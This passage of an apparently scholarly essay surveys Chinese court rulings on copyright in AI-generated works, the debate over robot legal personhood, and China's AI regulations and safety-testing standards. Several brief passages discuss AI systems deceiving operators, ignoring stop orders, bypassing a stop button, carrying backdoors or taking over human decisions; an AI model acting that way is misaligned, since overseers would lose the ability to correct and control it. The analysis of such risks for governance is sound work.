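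The Nanshan court looked beyond the two minutes of automatic writing and counted a Tencent team's earlier choices as part of creation. The team had chosen the data, the conditions that would trigger an article, the template and the body of text on which the program drew. The judges reasoned that an ordinary writer chooses and writes at about the same time, while a gap between the two is inherent in software writing. Wang had seen templates as a reason to deny originality, but this court found originality in the choice of template. The weakness in this reasoning is that the same template can be used for thousands of articles, so choosing it is harder to see as a choice about any one of them. Mondaq's *AI Generated Content: Chinese Courts' Shifting Views on Copyright* reports that Yingxun had to pay 1,500 yuan, including costs, and that neither side appealed.

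Foreign readers often took the two rulings as opposites. The title of a 2019 journal note on the Feilin judgment of 25 April, *Beijing Internet Court denies copyright to works created solely by artificial intelligence*, omits that the firm established its own text as a work. Lee (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Cases in China*, argues that the cases were quite similar, because both courts protected text that humans had written with AI assistance and treated it as a company's or firm's work. Lee is right about the results but understates the difference in reasoning. The Beijing court gave no authorship to someone who sets up a search, whereas the Shenzhen court gave it to people who set up a program.

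### The woman at dusk

*Li v. Liu* extended the question to generative AI. On 24 February 2023 the plaintiff, Li, used the image model Stable Diffusion to make a photorealistic portrait of a young woman at dusk, and posted it online with the tag "AI illustration". A week later Liu used the image to illustrate a poem on another platform, without the watermark that identified Li's account.

Li showed the court how the picture was made. Li had picked a model and an add-on, then typed a description of the woman's face, hair and pose, as well as the lighting and style of film. Li also entered a list of things to avoid, almost all of it copied from an online forum. After seeing the first image, Li reduced the add-on's influence, changed the last digits of the random seed (the number from which the model starts a picture) and added to the description.

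The judges accepted that the model had "drawn" most of the lines and colours. But they found that Li had designed the figure through prompts, set the composition through parameters, and shown aesthetic judgement by revising the result. Different prompts and settings had produced different pictures in court, so the image was not a "mechanical" result that anyone would have got. The judges stressed that courts would have to assess other AI images individually. They ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, the statutory minimum.

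Li kept looking at the results and revising them, which is stronger evidence of creative choice than changing the seed. A new seed changes the picture, but Li could hardly have known how, and picking one number over another expresses nothing.

The court's comparison with a commissioned painting also helps Li less than it seems to. When a client tells a painter what to paint, the painter is normally the author. The judges distinguished Stable Diffusion because a painter has a will of their own and the model has none, so only Li could have made the creative choices. But if giving instructions does not make the client an author when a human carries them out, it is unclear why it would when a machine does. Perhaps nobody is the author, as the same court said of database reports in 2019.

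The judges relied partly on policy, wanting copyright to encourage people to create with the newest tools, as it had with cameras. They also held that Li had to label the image clearly as AI-made, which addresses the concealment problem in Wang's theory when people follow the rule.

### Proof of human choice

Li won because Li could reproduce the process, which Zhou, the claimant in a later case, could not do. Zhou claimed to have created an AI image of a crystal cat pendant and accused a former business partner of using it in promotions without permission. Zhou had no records of the original prompts and offered only attempts to recreate the image with the same software during the lawsuit. The Beijing Internet Court rejected this "after-the-fact simulation" and ruled against Zhou, who also lost on appeal. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to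 Claim Copyright Protection* dates the court's announcement to 16 September 2025.

AI images can still be works after Zhou's case, which did not overturn *Li v. Liu*, but a claimant must now explain the idea behind the image, the prompts, and how they selected and changed the output, with evidence for each. Judge Wang Yanjie commented that generating an image takes much less intellectual effort than painting one, and advised creators to keep detailed records. This favours careful professionals over people who make pictures on their phones and don't keep the conversation.

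The courts have thus adopted Wang Qian's method of examining the process, but they often reach Yi's result of protecting the human side. Some recent scholarship is stricter. In *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现* (*Realising the Functions of Copyright Law in the Age of AI*), Wan and Li Yalan (2026) argue that even elaborate prompts do not necessarily establish originality, because the machine weakens the causal link between what a person does and the output. On that view, the length of the plaintiff Li's list of prompts would matter less than how far the prompts determined the picture.

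These rulings are not binding precedents. China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* warns that the Beijing Internet Court's model cases may carry limited authority unless the Supreme People's Court has also selected them. A court elsewhere could require more or less human input.

### What was left for the machine to own

The courts could decide all of these disputes without treating an AI as an owner. A law firm, a technology company and an individual each established rights in their own names, and Zhou failed because evidence about a human was missing. The judges in *Feilin* expressly considered machine ownership and thought it "inappropriate to break the basic norms of civil subjects" while existing law could protect the investment in software. The court in *Li v. Liu* pointed out that the statute allows only humans, companies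 and other organisations to be authors, so the model could not be one. It also ruled out the model's designers, who had made a tool and had disclaimed rights in its output.

Ding Wenjie wrote in 2023, in *通用人工智能视野下著作权法的逻辑回归* (*The Return to Copyright Law's Own Logic in the Age of General AI*), that mainstream Chinese scholars held this "tool theory", which denies AI any status as a legal subject in copyright.

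Ownership remains unclear when no human made enough of the choices. Scholars who have considered this propose fewer rights rather than a new rights-holder. Ding would ask who contributed most to the original expression. If the AI did, and existing incentives are enough to keep such output coming, the law need not give anyone an extra reward. Yu Wenwen (2022), in *再论人工智能生成内容在著作权法上的权益归属* (*Ownership of AI-Generated Content in Copyright Law Revisited*), would put the output of largely autonomous machines in the public domain, because copyright exists to encourage human authors.

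Copyright was therefore no longer a good practical reason for robot personhood, although it could not settle who should pay when a robot injures someone. The judges left themselves some room by referring in 2019 to the current level of technology and saying in 2023 that generative models lack free will "at the present stage" (现阶段). Even if a later court found that a model had a will, the statute's list of possible authors would still exclude it until the legislature changed the law.

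## How far did legal scholars turn from robot personhood to regulation, and why?

*Oriental Law* had already published several of the main papers on robot personhood when it carried an attack on the whole field in issue 5 of 2019. In it, Liu Yanhong, a law professor at Southeast University in Nanjing, complained that colleagues writing about AI had abandoned common sense and called their work "anti-intellectual" (反智化). Scholars were writing about regulation before her article appeared, and some still argue for personhood, so it is a poor dividing line between the two debates.

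### Borrowed concepts, false problems and missing doctrine

Liu Yanhong thought many writers were calling machines "AI" when they were only automatic. An automatic machine repeats a process, while an autonomous one makes choices. Scholars often opened with the death of a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany in 2015, supposedly the first killing by a robot. She answered that the machine could not think and had only run its program. By the same reasoning, she argued, an injury caused by a tractor would be a problem for AI law. Other scholars had treated theft from cash machines as a challenge of the AI age, although China had had the machines since 1987 and lawyers had long argued about whether anyone can deceive one. Her criticism applies well to Liu Xianquan, who thought cash machines were slightly human.

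She also accused the field of inventing false problems (伪问题). Her main example was Sophia, the robot that Saudi Arabia made a citizen and that once said it wanted to destroy humans. Some lawyers treated Sophia as a test case for theories of legal personality, but she regarded the affair as publicity. She considered copyright in machine output another false problem, arguing that a program that follows templates creates nothing, so existing law already denies its output protection. She was right that existing law could provide an answer, but courts later protected Tencent's stock report and Li's AI image, contrary to what she expected.

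Her last criticism was that AI scholars had given up legal doctrine (法教义学), the method of working out answers from existing rules and principles so that the parts of the law remain compatible. She thought they were making ad hoc policy proposals instead, and that robot personhood was the extreme case because it solves one problem and creates several. If a machine owned a copyright, for example, it is unclear whether the machine would sue in its own name when its developer took the credit, whether the developer would need its consent to change its program, and whether anybody could still own the machine.

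Supporters of this research could reply that legislatures should prepare in advance (未雨绸缪). Liu Yanhong answered that criminal law prevents harm by influencing people, and that nobody can deter a machine that does not exist. Liu argued that a ban on drunk driving would have been pointless under the Qin and Han emperors, however wise they were, and that lawyers who prepare for imaginary beings should also write rules for aliens and Iron Man. Liu also doubted that a machine more intelligent than humans, with a will of its own, would accept a legal status that today's professors had designed for it.

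If a future machine will ignore human law, as she said in that last answer, then the law has to act before anyone builds the machine, and it has to bind the builders. This conclusion goes further than she wanted, but she came close to it when she remarked that technical standards for developers and users could achieve everything her opponents hoped to achieve by "punishing" a robot.

She said, without giving figures, that the number of criminal-law papers on AI grew "explosively" from 2017. She wondered whether the rush was an "academic show" by authors seeking citations.

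### A reply that also rejected personhood

Liu Renwen (2020) responded to her in *知的エージェントをめぐる刑事上のリスク及びその責任帰属* (*Criminal Risks of Intelligent Agents and the Attribution of Responsibility*), a paper for a Chinese-Japanese symposium. He granted that her criticism gave the more radical scholars a reason to reflect, but insisted that criminal risk from AI was a "true problem". His cases included the Volkswagen death, a Chinese platform that used AI in 2015 to crack image-based login tests and harvest personal data, and fatal accidents involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018. He was careless to reuse the Volkswagen case without answering her objection. The Tesla is a better example because, unlike a tractor, it had software to perceive its surroundings, and that software mistook the bright side of a lorry for the sky.

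Liu Renwen thought existing legal doctrine could handle machines with little autonomy, but that scholars had to propose new legislation for more autonomous ones. In Liu's view, this legislation would later provide a basis for doctrinal analysis.

He also opposed putting robots on trial. He asked supporters of robot punishment why, if rewriting a robot's program would stop it from reoffending, nobody had written the program that way to begin with. He preferred preventive measures that do not depend on blame. If a system had seriously harmed people and the evidence showed it would go on doing so, judicial authorities could consult technical experts and then order measures to remove the danger. This amounts to a legal power to disable a machine. It applies only after serious harm, though, and he doubted that humans could destroy a machine that had escaped their control.

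At the end of 2019, Yu Chong cited the critique in *Global Law Review* and drew a more practical conclusion. Yu wanted companies to run compliance programmes covering the design, deployment and use of AI, and criminal law to reward effective programmes with lighter penalties or none. Yu could build on a draft data-security rule from that year, which would have required network operators to name a responsible person if they collected important data. But Yu's scheme leaves out dangers that a company can neither explain nor control. Unless another rule stopped companies from building systems that pose these dangers, they would have no duty under the programme when they lost control of one, which is when the harm could be greatest.

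### What anyone has counted

No published study appears to count Chinese articles on AI law across the whole period from 2017 to 2026. The nearest evidence is a count of all AI articles in the Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index (CSSCI), a selective list of academic journals. Wuhan University Library (2021), in *人文社科领域人工智能研究论文及基金项目分析* (*An Analysis of AI Papers and Funded Projects in the Humanities and Social Sciences*), found 6,188 such articles from 2017 to September 2021. Chinese output grew fast after the State Council published its 2017 Plan. In the corresponding international indexes, which held 8,439 articles, fast growth began only in 2019.

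The Plan may have been less decisive in law than the comparison suggests. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2019) describes 3,931 articles on AI collected from HeinOnline, an international database of law journals. The number of articles rose especially between 2016 and 2018, so lawyers elsewhere became interested at about the same time without a Chinese plan to prompt them.

*基于文献计量分析的法学核心刊物发文现状及研究热点分析* (*A Bibliometric Analysis of Core Law Journals*) covers 13,700 articles published in Chinese law journals from 2016 to 2021. "Artificial intelligence" was among the leading keywords, along with "Civil Code", "rule of law", "proportionality" and "judicial reform". This confirms a boom in writing on AI but doesn't show which AI questions the articles addressed, since an article on robot guilt and one on facial recognition may carry the same keyword.

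Zhu Dongyun and Chu Jianxun (2024), in *中国人工智能研究热点与趋势* (*Hotspots and Trends in Chinese AI Research*), examined CSSCI articles on AI in all subjects from 2017 to 2023. They found that research took off in 2017 and surged in 2018, and that legal regulation was among the main themes, along with ethics, management and education. They also listed the status of AI machines as a likely topic of future research, which suggests that interest in the question did not end in 2019.

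Robot personhood may never have been the field's main topic. *中国数字法学研究的奠基与深拓* (*The Foundation and Deepening of Digital Law Research in China*; Song Baozhen and Zhao Qiang, 2024) divides the work of 2018 to 2023 into three phases. The first centred on smart courts. The second covered privacy, platforms, algorithms and online crime, while the legislature was preparing the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law. Neither phase centred on robot personhood. Ye Liangfang observed in 2019 that criminal lawyers, unlike scholars in other disciplines, concentrated on whether AI could bear responsibility. The move from personhood to regulation therefore probably describes criminal law, and a small part of civil law, better than Chinese legal scholarship as a whole.

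Keyword counts would be misleading even if someone ran them for all ten years, partly because editors influence what gets published. Sun Jianwei (2026), in *法學學術期刊如何回應數字法學* (*How Law Journals Respond to Digital Law*), credits law journals with leading the discussion as well as publishing it. Vocabulary also changes, so an author who wrote about "robots" in 2018 might now write about "generative AI" or "agents".

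Growth in the whole field is the most serious source of error when measuring this shift by share of articles. Suppose journals printed 40 articles on personhood and 60 on other AI questions in 2018, and then 40 and 360 in 2025. Personhood's share would have dropped from 40 to 10 per cent even though nobody had lost interest in it.

A better test would collect every AI article published in a fixed list of CSSCI law journals from 2017 to 2026, and count all the articles those journals published. Two readers would independently sort each AI article by its main question and separately record whether its author accepts legal personhood, rejects it or leaves the question open. They would have to leave out the large literature on AI as a tool for judges. *国内外司法人工智能研究热点与前瞻* (*Research on Judicial AI at Home and Abroad*) covers 440 core papers on that subject.

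| Main question of the article | Likely keywords | Why keywords are not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI hold rights, duties or guilt? | Legal subject (法律主体), legal personality (法律人格) | Opponents of personhood use the same words as supporters |
| Who owns what AI produces? | Copyright (著作权), originality (独创性) | Some authors connect ownership with personhood and others don't |
| What must developers, providers and users do? | Regulation (规制), compliance (合规) | The duties may belong to a scheme for personhood |
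| How can humans keep AI under control? | Safety/security (安全), loss of control (失控) | Guo Shaofei warned of loss of control in 2018 while arguing for personhood |

If scholars turned away from personhood, the number of articles on it should fall, and the people who wrote them should appear in other rows of the table. A falling share alone isn't enough evidence, because it could also result from newcomers writing about other topics.

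### Personhood after the critique

Jia Jian (2021) went further than most of the earlier supporters. In *被害者視角：刑法何以保護人工智能體？* (*The Victim's Perspective*), Jia argued that criminal law should protect robots as victims. Under this proposal, the State Council would first issue a regulation against damaging or abusing humanlike robots, and serious violations would become crimes against social order. Once the law recognised robots as subjects, destroying one would be comparable to killing a person. Jia's best evidence is the reaction of an American colonel who stopped a test of a mine-clearing robot because he could not bear to watch it drag itself along on its last leg. Such feelings are a reason to restrict how people treat robots, but they are equally a reason if the law still treats robots as things.

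In 2024 the journal *Legal Forum* (法学论坛) published at least three papers in favour of some legal status for AI. Ling Chen (2024), in *有限理性存在者* (*Bounded Rational Beings*), would grant graded rights to robots that can reason about what would have happened under different conditions. *生成式人工智能的发展与刑事责任能力的生成* (*The Development of Generative AI and the Emergence of Criminal Capacity*, 2024) argues that ChatGPT may one day bear guilt even though it is not human, is not alive, has no brain and does not fit existing punishments. Even if those four objections fail, that is no reason to think that such a system has free will, which the article then presumes is possible.

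The third paper, *确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考* (*Rethinking the Legal Subject Status of AI*, 2024), proposes treating AI agents like people with limited capacity for civil acts, a category that includes older children, and giving them guardians. This would answer Feng Jie's objection that robots lack a human representative. Guo's question about the overspending care robot is also less hypothetical now that software agents can place orders for their users. But the paper bases part of its argument on models' parameter counts approaching the scale of the human brain, and size alone does not show that a system understands a duty.

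A fourth proposal from that year, *人工智能法律拟制主体地位再探* (*Further Exploration of AI as a Subject by Legal Fiction*, 2024), includes rules for creating and terminating an AI subject, appointing its supervisor, giving it property and preventing harm. Much of this is in effect regulation, so the proposal is hard to classify in a simple count of "personhood" against "regulation".

Criminal lawyers have taken several approaches. In 2025, Wu Yisen wanted to treat AI as an actor without criminal capacity and reuse the rules on people who commit a crime together. Under those rules, if one participant goes beyond the common plan, the others are not automatically liable for the extra acts. A court might reason similarly about a user whose AI did more than they asked. Liu Xianquan (2025) has moved to a more conventional subject in *人工智能时代公民隐私权的刑法保护* (*The Criminal Law Protection of Citizens' Privacy Rights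 in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*), but keeps the same three stages of AI.

Zhou Guangquan (2026), a professor at Tsinghua, discusses only human negligence in *人工智能时代的过失犯论* (*Theory of Negligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*). Zhou asks whether designers and manufacturers could control the risk and had planned safeguards that were reasonable for the technology of the time. They need not have foreseen the particular accident, but a vague unease is not enough to convict them. Zhou's view of who should answer for AI is close to Liu Yanhong's, though Zhou puts solving problems above building a system and Liu does the reverse. All three articles appeared in themed symposia in *The Jurist* (法学家), so the editors helped choose the subject.

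Arguments about status have also entered the ethics of AI safety. Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue, in *逆向价值对齐困境下人工智能治理范式重构* (*Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*), fear that attempts to give AI human values could reverse, with an AI deceiving people about its values, taking over their decisions and finally imposing its values on them. They propose treating humans and AI as two balanced subjects, which is hard to reconcile with the usual demand that humans stay in charge.

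### Why attention moved

Criticism from colleagues explains part of the change in criminal law, where Yu Chong and Liu Renwen both took up Liu Yanhong's article, but it cannot explain how the change began. Some months before her article was published, Wu Shenkuo and Shi Jiali (2019) had called for "safe, reliable, controllable" AI through data-security law and company risk controls in *数据安全视域下的人工智能风险应对研究* (*Responding to AI Risk from the Perspective of Data Security*). Yu Chong also cites articles from 2018 on regulating algorithms and the social risks of AI. The criticism did not end speculative work either, since Sun Jianwei reports in 2026 that digital-law scholars are still often accused of anti-intellectualism.

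Funding did not dictate the answer either, at least in the one case where an official grant supported both sides. Jia Jian argued for robots as legal subjects with a grant from Chongqing's education commission for research on AI and criminal responsibility. *AI刑事责任主体否定论的法理与哲理证成* (*The Jurisprudential and Philosophical Case against AI as a Subject of Criminal Responsibility*), by Feng Wenjie and Li Yongsheng (2020), acknowledges a grant with the same number but argues the opposite.

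Scholars could also cite official priorities in support of very different arguments. Liu Xianquan opened an article on the criminal responsibility of machines with the 2017 Plan and Xi Jinping's 2018 remark that AI was a strategic question, while Wu and Shi cited the same Plan in an article about data security.

Chinese legal scholars had turned to data and algorithms several years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Large models such as ChatGPT certainly made regulation more urgent, but some scholars also used ChatGPT to reopen the case for personhood. Yang Yanchao (2024), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, however, considers the new theories of AI law inseparable from these models. In *大模型时代我国人工智能法学理论体系的构建* (*Construction of China's AI Law Theoretical System in the Era of Foundation Models*), Yang credits them with renewing theory and advancing legal practice.

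The shift was partly international, so Chinese politics alone is too narrow an explanation. *Charting the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Qiu, Cheng and Huang, 2025) examined 6,084 English-language articles from 2015 to 2025 and found a move from theoretical debate towards implementation and regulation. Its annual figures are hard to reconcile with that total, and it covers ethics rather than law, but the trend it found runs in the same direction as the one in Chinese legal scholarship.

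Legislation on data and algorithms seems the best explanation for the growth of regulatory scholarship in China. A new statute gives legal scholars text to interpret, gaps to criticise and, eventually, cases to study, and it creates readers for their work. In *法学研究目标受众选择的大数据分析* (*A Big-Data Analysis of the Target Audiences of Legal Research*), Zhou Xiang and Liu Dongliang used machine learning to classify about 25,000 articles published in core law journals over some twenty years. Nearly 30 per cent served administrative agencies or judicial bodies. The choice of audience was significantly related to an article's reach and its chance of funding, and Zhou and Liu warned that scholars who chase publication and money risk "cognitive capture" (认知俘获). The correlation does not show which came first, but authors can still use it to decide whom to write for.

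By June 2026 some scholars thought the concern with danger had gone too far. *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* (*AI Legislation in China: From Preventing Risk to Seeking Fit*, 2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, takes regulation for granted but blames "risk anxiety" for calls to regulate everything early and strictly. Scholars never had a comparable body of law on personhood to argue over. Granting personhood would almost certainly have required a statute, whereas a paper on data or algorithms could help a regulator, a judge or a company's lawyers.

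## What do China's binding rules mean by safe and controllable AI?

China's binding AI regulations seldom define "controllable" (可控), a term they took from soft law. The expert committee called for safe and controllable AI in 2019, then made "controllable and trustworthy" (可控可信) one of six basic requirements in its ethical norms of September 2021.

Regulators can mean at least three things by "controllable". They may want to control content, so that a chatbot doesn't produce forbidden text. They may want the provider to control its service, which means knowing who uses it, correcting its faults and taking it offline if necessary. Or they may want people to be able to interrupt and redirect a system that acts on its own. An AI agent that never wrote a forbidden sentence could still ignore an order to stop, so passing a content test is little evidence that people can interrupt and redirect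 it. China's binding rules cover content in great detail and the provider's duties fairly thoroughly, but they contain little on systems that act on their own.

### The rules in order

The law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (*A Panorama of China's AI Regulations*) (2026) treats the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms as the start of the system. Later rules mostly add to earlier ones. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that a companion app must still comply with the rules on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI.

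Several duties in the table apply only to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning services that can influence what many people think or get them to act together. "Filing" means registering details of an algorithm or model with the CAC.

| Rule, and when it took effect | Whom it binds | Harm it names | Main duties | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation, March 2022 | Online services that use algorithms to recommend, rank, filter, dispatch or generate | Illegal content, addiction, unfair pricing, mistreatment of platform workers | Offer an off switch for personalisation; file and assess opinion-shaping services | CAC and three other agencies |
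| Deep synthesis, January 2023 | Providers of AI-generated text, images, sound and video, and their technical suppliers | Deception, fake news, illegal content | Verify users' identity, screen inputs and outputs, label content; file opinion-shaping services | CAC, industry ministry, police |
| Generative AI, August 2023 | Providers serving the public in mainland China, including foreign ones | Illegal content, discrimination, infringement of others' rights | Use lawful training data, stop illegal output, handle complaints; assess and file opinion-shaping services | CAC and six other agencies |
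| Science ethics review, December 2023 | Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies | Risks to life, health, public order and the environment | Get an ethics committee's approval before sensitive research | The committee, then outside experts for listed projects |
| Content labelling, September 2025 | Generative services, platforms, app stores and users | People mistaking synthetic content for real | Add visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata | Platforms and app stores, under the CAC and three other agencies |
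| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20, January 2026 | The state | AI risk in general | Support research, improve ethical norms, strengthen risk monitoring and supervision | No checking procedure in the article |
| AI ethics review, spring 2026 | Organisations doing AI research and development | Risks to dignity, public order, life, health and the environment | Get approval based on six criteria, one of them controllability | The committee, then outside experts for listed projects |
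| Human-like AI companions, July 2026 | Providers of continuing emotional interaction to the public | Dependence, manipulation, self-harm, illegal content | Detect crises, let users leave, protect minors, assess safety | Provincial CAC offices and app stores |

The Cybersecurity Law is the only statute in the table, and its AI article is the least demanding of companies. According to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025), legislators added the article after some Standing Committee members, local governments and members of the public asked for a response to AI. The duties listed by the law firm HSF Kramer (2025) include supporting basic research and promoting infrastructure, which both fall on the state. The same amendment raised fines for breaches of cybersecurity duties, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), but the law does not specify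 how companies must control a model. China has no comprehensive AI law in force, so the more specific duties are in the lower-ranking rules.

In the 2022 algorithm rules, human control largely means that a human can override the algorithm to change what people read. Article 11 requires providers to set up mechanisms for "manual intervention" (人工干预) and user choice, and to display information that fits mainstream values on home pages, trending lists and pop-up windows.

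The generative AI rules extend this to model output. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. This amounts to control over the model, because the provider has to change how it behaves. But the duty applies only when there is illegal content, so a model that deceived its operators without producing any would not trigger it.

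The labelling rules aim to help people recognise AI-generated content and place no requirements on the model itself. A provider may supply content without a visible label if a user requests it and accepts responsibility for labelling, and the provider keeps records for at least six months.

### A chatbot goes through filing

In mid-2024, a company that wanted to open a general chatbot to the public needed a security assessment and filing under Article 17 of the generative AI rules if the chatbot could shape opinion. TC260-003, a TC260 document from February 2024, set the standard for the assessment (SESEC, 2024). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated the full text as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024).

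If the company had built the chatbot on another firm's foundation model, that model had to be already filed with the authorities. If it had trained its own, it had to sample each source of training data before and after collecting from it, and reject any source in which more than 5 per cent of the material was "illegal or unhealthy".

It would then prepare a list of forbidden keywords, which should have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 named risks. These sizes are recommendations and don't affect the overall result. The pass marks do:

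| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the 31 risks |
| Training data, checked with software | 10% of all data | At least 98% free of the 31 risks |
| Answers to questions designed to produce risky content | 1,000 questions for each of three checking methods | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
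| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last test stops the company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything. The chatbot must be willing to answer some questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so refusing all political questions is not a complete solution either.

The company could do the assessment itself or hire an outside assessor. For an in-house assessment, at least three responsible people had to sign the report, normally the legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the head of the assessment's legal part. The company submitted the report with its filing. If the company did not meet some provisions, it had to explain why and describe its plans to meet them, and the overall conclusion would be "partially met". TC260 did not specify what the regulator should do with such a report.

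After launch, the company had to monitor what users typed. If someone entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in one day, or was obviously trying to induce such output, the company had to take measures such as suspending that person's service. This is the most precise stopping rule in the document, and it restricts only that user's access, leaving the model available to everyone else.

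Under the 90 per cent mark, a chatbot that gave 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions would pass, whether those answers were mildly sexist or helped someone commit a serious crime, because the test counts each one equally regardless of severity. That is tolerable for insults, which each do limited damage, but it would be a poor standard for help with a biological weapon, where a single useful answer could matter more than the other 999.

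The drafters did address such dangers in the general provisions, where they told providers to watch the long-term risks of generative AI, to be cautious about systems able to deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves, and to focus on the risk of AI writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. But they attached no question bank or pass mark to these instructions, and the formal assessment covers only later chapters. An answer about weapons might still fail as a danger to national security, which is among the 31 risks, but the assessment has no comparable category for self-replication.

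A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025. CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), has the same percentages, but the tests of training data and refusals are now in an appendix of reference methods. The standard drops the fixed limits of three and five inputs and instead requires each provider to set its own limits and announce them to users. It also drops the clause on deception, self-replication and weapons.

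The new standard also requires providers to check regularly for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker can plant in a model and later trigger. This requirement covers one way a model might act against its provider's wishes, usually because of a human attacker. The standard has no equivalent test for a model that develops unwanted aims in ordinary training.

### Are the rules mainly about content?

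Judging by what regulators ask companies to measure, "safe" generative AI seems to mean mainly AI whose content is acceptable. TC260 allots at least 1,130 test questions to particular risks, and 850 of them cover violations of "core socialist values" and discrimination. The first category includes terrorism and pornography as well as subversion. Every numerical pass mark concerns either the training data or what the chatbot writes or refuses to write.

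The answer is less clear if we consider all the duties in the rules. The 2022 rules prohibit algorithms from setting unreasonable price differences, such as charging a loyal customer more for the same hotel room, even though this produces no forbidden content. They also forbid algorithms that induce addiction or excessive spending, four years before the companion rules. Other duties concern privacy, workers' conditions and the right to turn off personalisation, which are not only matters of content. The rules are better described as covering a wide range of harms to users and to the state, with precise tests mainly for content.

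The generative AI rules exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could therefore run a very capable model internally for months before it had to file anything under these rules, and loss of control could happen in that time. The ethics review rules are the main exception, because they apply to research and development.

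### Who must be able to intervene?

The 2023 rules on ethics review, translated by CSET as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), cover work ranging from animal experiments to algorithms. An organisation that does sensitive research in AI, medicine or the life sciences must set up a committee of at least seven people. A project needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present, and the committee can later suspend or end it. The committee must consider whether an algorithm's design and use are fair, transparent, reliable and controllable, but the rules don't define any of these terms.

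Ten government departments came closer to a definition in 2026, in trial measures specifically for AI. According to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), a committee judging whether a system is "controllable and trustworthy" must ask three things:

- Can the system cope with open environments, extreme situations and interference?
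- Can users control, guide and intervene in its basic operation?
- Does the organisation have plans for continuous monitoring and for emergencies?

The second question is the closest China's binding rules come to addressing control of a model that acts on its own. It gives users the power to intervene, whereas the content rules give that power to providers and regulators. This makes sense for a delivery robot, since the person beside it may need to stop it. But users may be the wrong people to rely on when an agent does thousands of tasks while they sleep, or when they are misusing it. The departments also set no test for whether an intervention works. A committee could approve a system because it has a stop button without finding out whether the system would try to bypass the button.

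According to Geopolitechs, the Chinese criteria emphasize controllability more than Western frameworks do. This is doubtful for the European Union's AI Act, because Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The 2026 list of projects that need a second review by outside experts includes three kinds of AI project: systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; models that can influence public opinion; and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk. All three were on the 2023 list. A self-driving system would presumably fall under the third. A general-purpose agent is harder to classify, because the third entry depends on where people use a system as well as how autonomous it is.

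Under Article 26, a project may not need the expert review if it already requires filing or approval under rules such as those on generative AI, and that procedure covers ethical compliance. This saves companies from doing the same work twice, but it could leave a gap. The numerical tests in the filing process measure content, so a chatbot that scores well on them might avoid the outside review in which experts could have asked about control, though its own ethics committee would still have to ask about it.

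It is too early to know how strictly committees will apply the criteria. In May 2026 the industry ministry began a pilot programme in selected provincial-level regions to work out how to conduct the reviews, as Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported.

### Acting early and revising often

The patchwork of rules follows a theory of regulation as well as bureaucratic habit. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the committee behind the 2019 principles, is the best-known Chinese advocate of "agile governance" (敏捷治理), the last of the eight principles. Xue and Zhao Jing set out the idea in a 2019 article on emerging industries. Regulators can't know all the risks of a new technology in advance, and companies usually know more about it than they do. If regulators wait until they fully understand the technology, they will act too late, but a strict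 early law may ban the wrong things. Xue and Zhao therefore wanted regulators to respond quickly with fairly light measures, stay in contact with companies, and revise the measures as they learn.

Regulators need a way to decide which services require more than a light measure. In a 2024 article, Xue, Jia Kai and Zhao linked agile governance to sorting AI into types and choosing policy tools for each. The corresponding legal term is graded regulation (分类分级监管), which means sorting AI systems by type and level of risk and setting duties to match. It appears in Article 3 of both the generative AI rules and the companion rules, next to a promise of "inclusive and prudent" supervision.

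The influence may be quite direct. The main drafters of TC260-003 include a Jia Kai and a Zhao Jing, listed side by side, who are probably Xue's co-authors, since Tsinghua was one of the drafting organisations. The practice also fits the theory. Four of the eight rules in the table are officially "interim" or "trial", and TC260's limits of three and five inputs lasted less than two years before providers could choose their own.

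Under Article 23 of the 2022 algorithm rules, regulators grade services by their power over public opinion, the type of content, the number of users, the importance of the data and how far the algorithm interferes with users' behaviour. These are reasonable measures of a news app's social reach, but none of them measures what a model can do. A model with few users but dangerous hacking abilities could therefore get a low grade.

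Agile governance also depends on early mistakes being small enough to correct. This is much less plausible for loss of control than for a badly drafted labelling duty or a companion app that keeps teenagers up at night. The first serious loss of control might be irreversible, so regulators would need strict tests before they had any accidents to learn from. Xue's approach doesn't rule out such tests, but it gives less guidance on when to impose them.

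### What the companion rules change

In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued rules on services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual friends and partners. Customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools are outside the rules if they don't involve such interaction.

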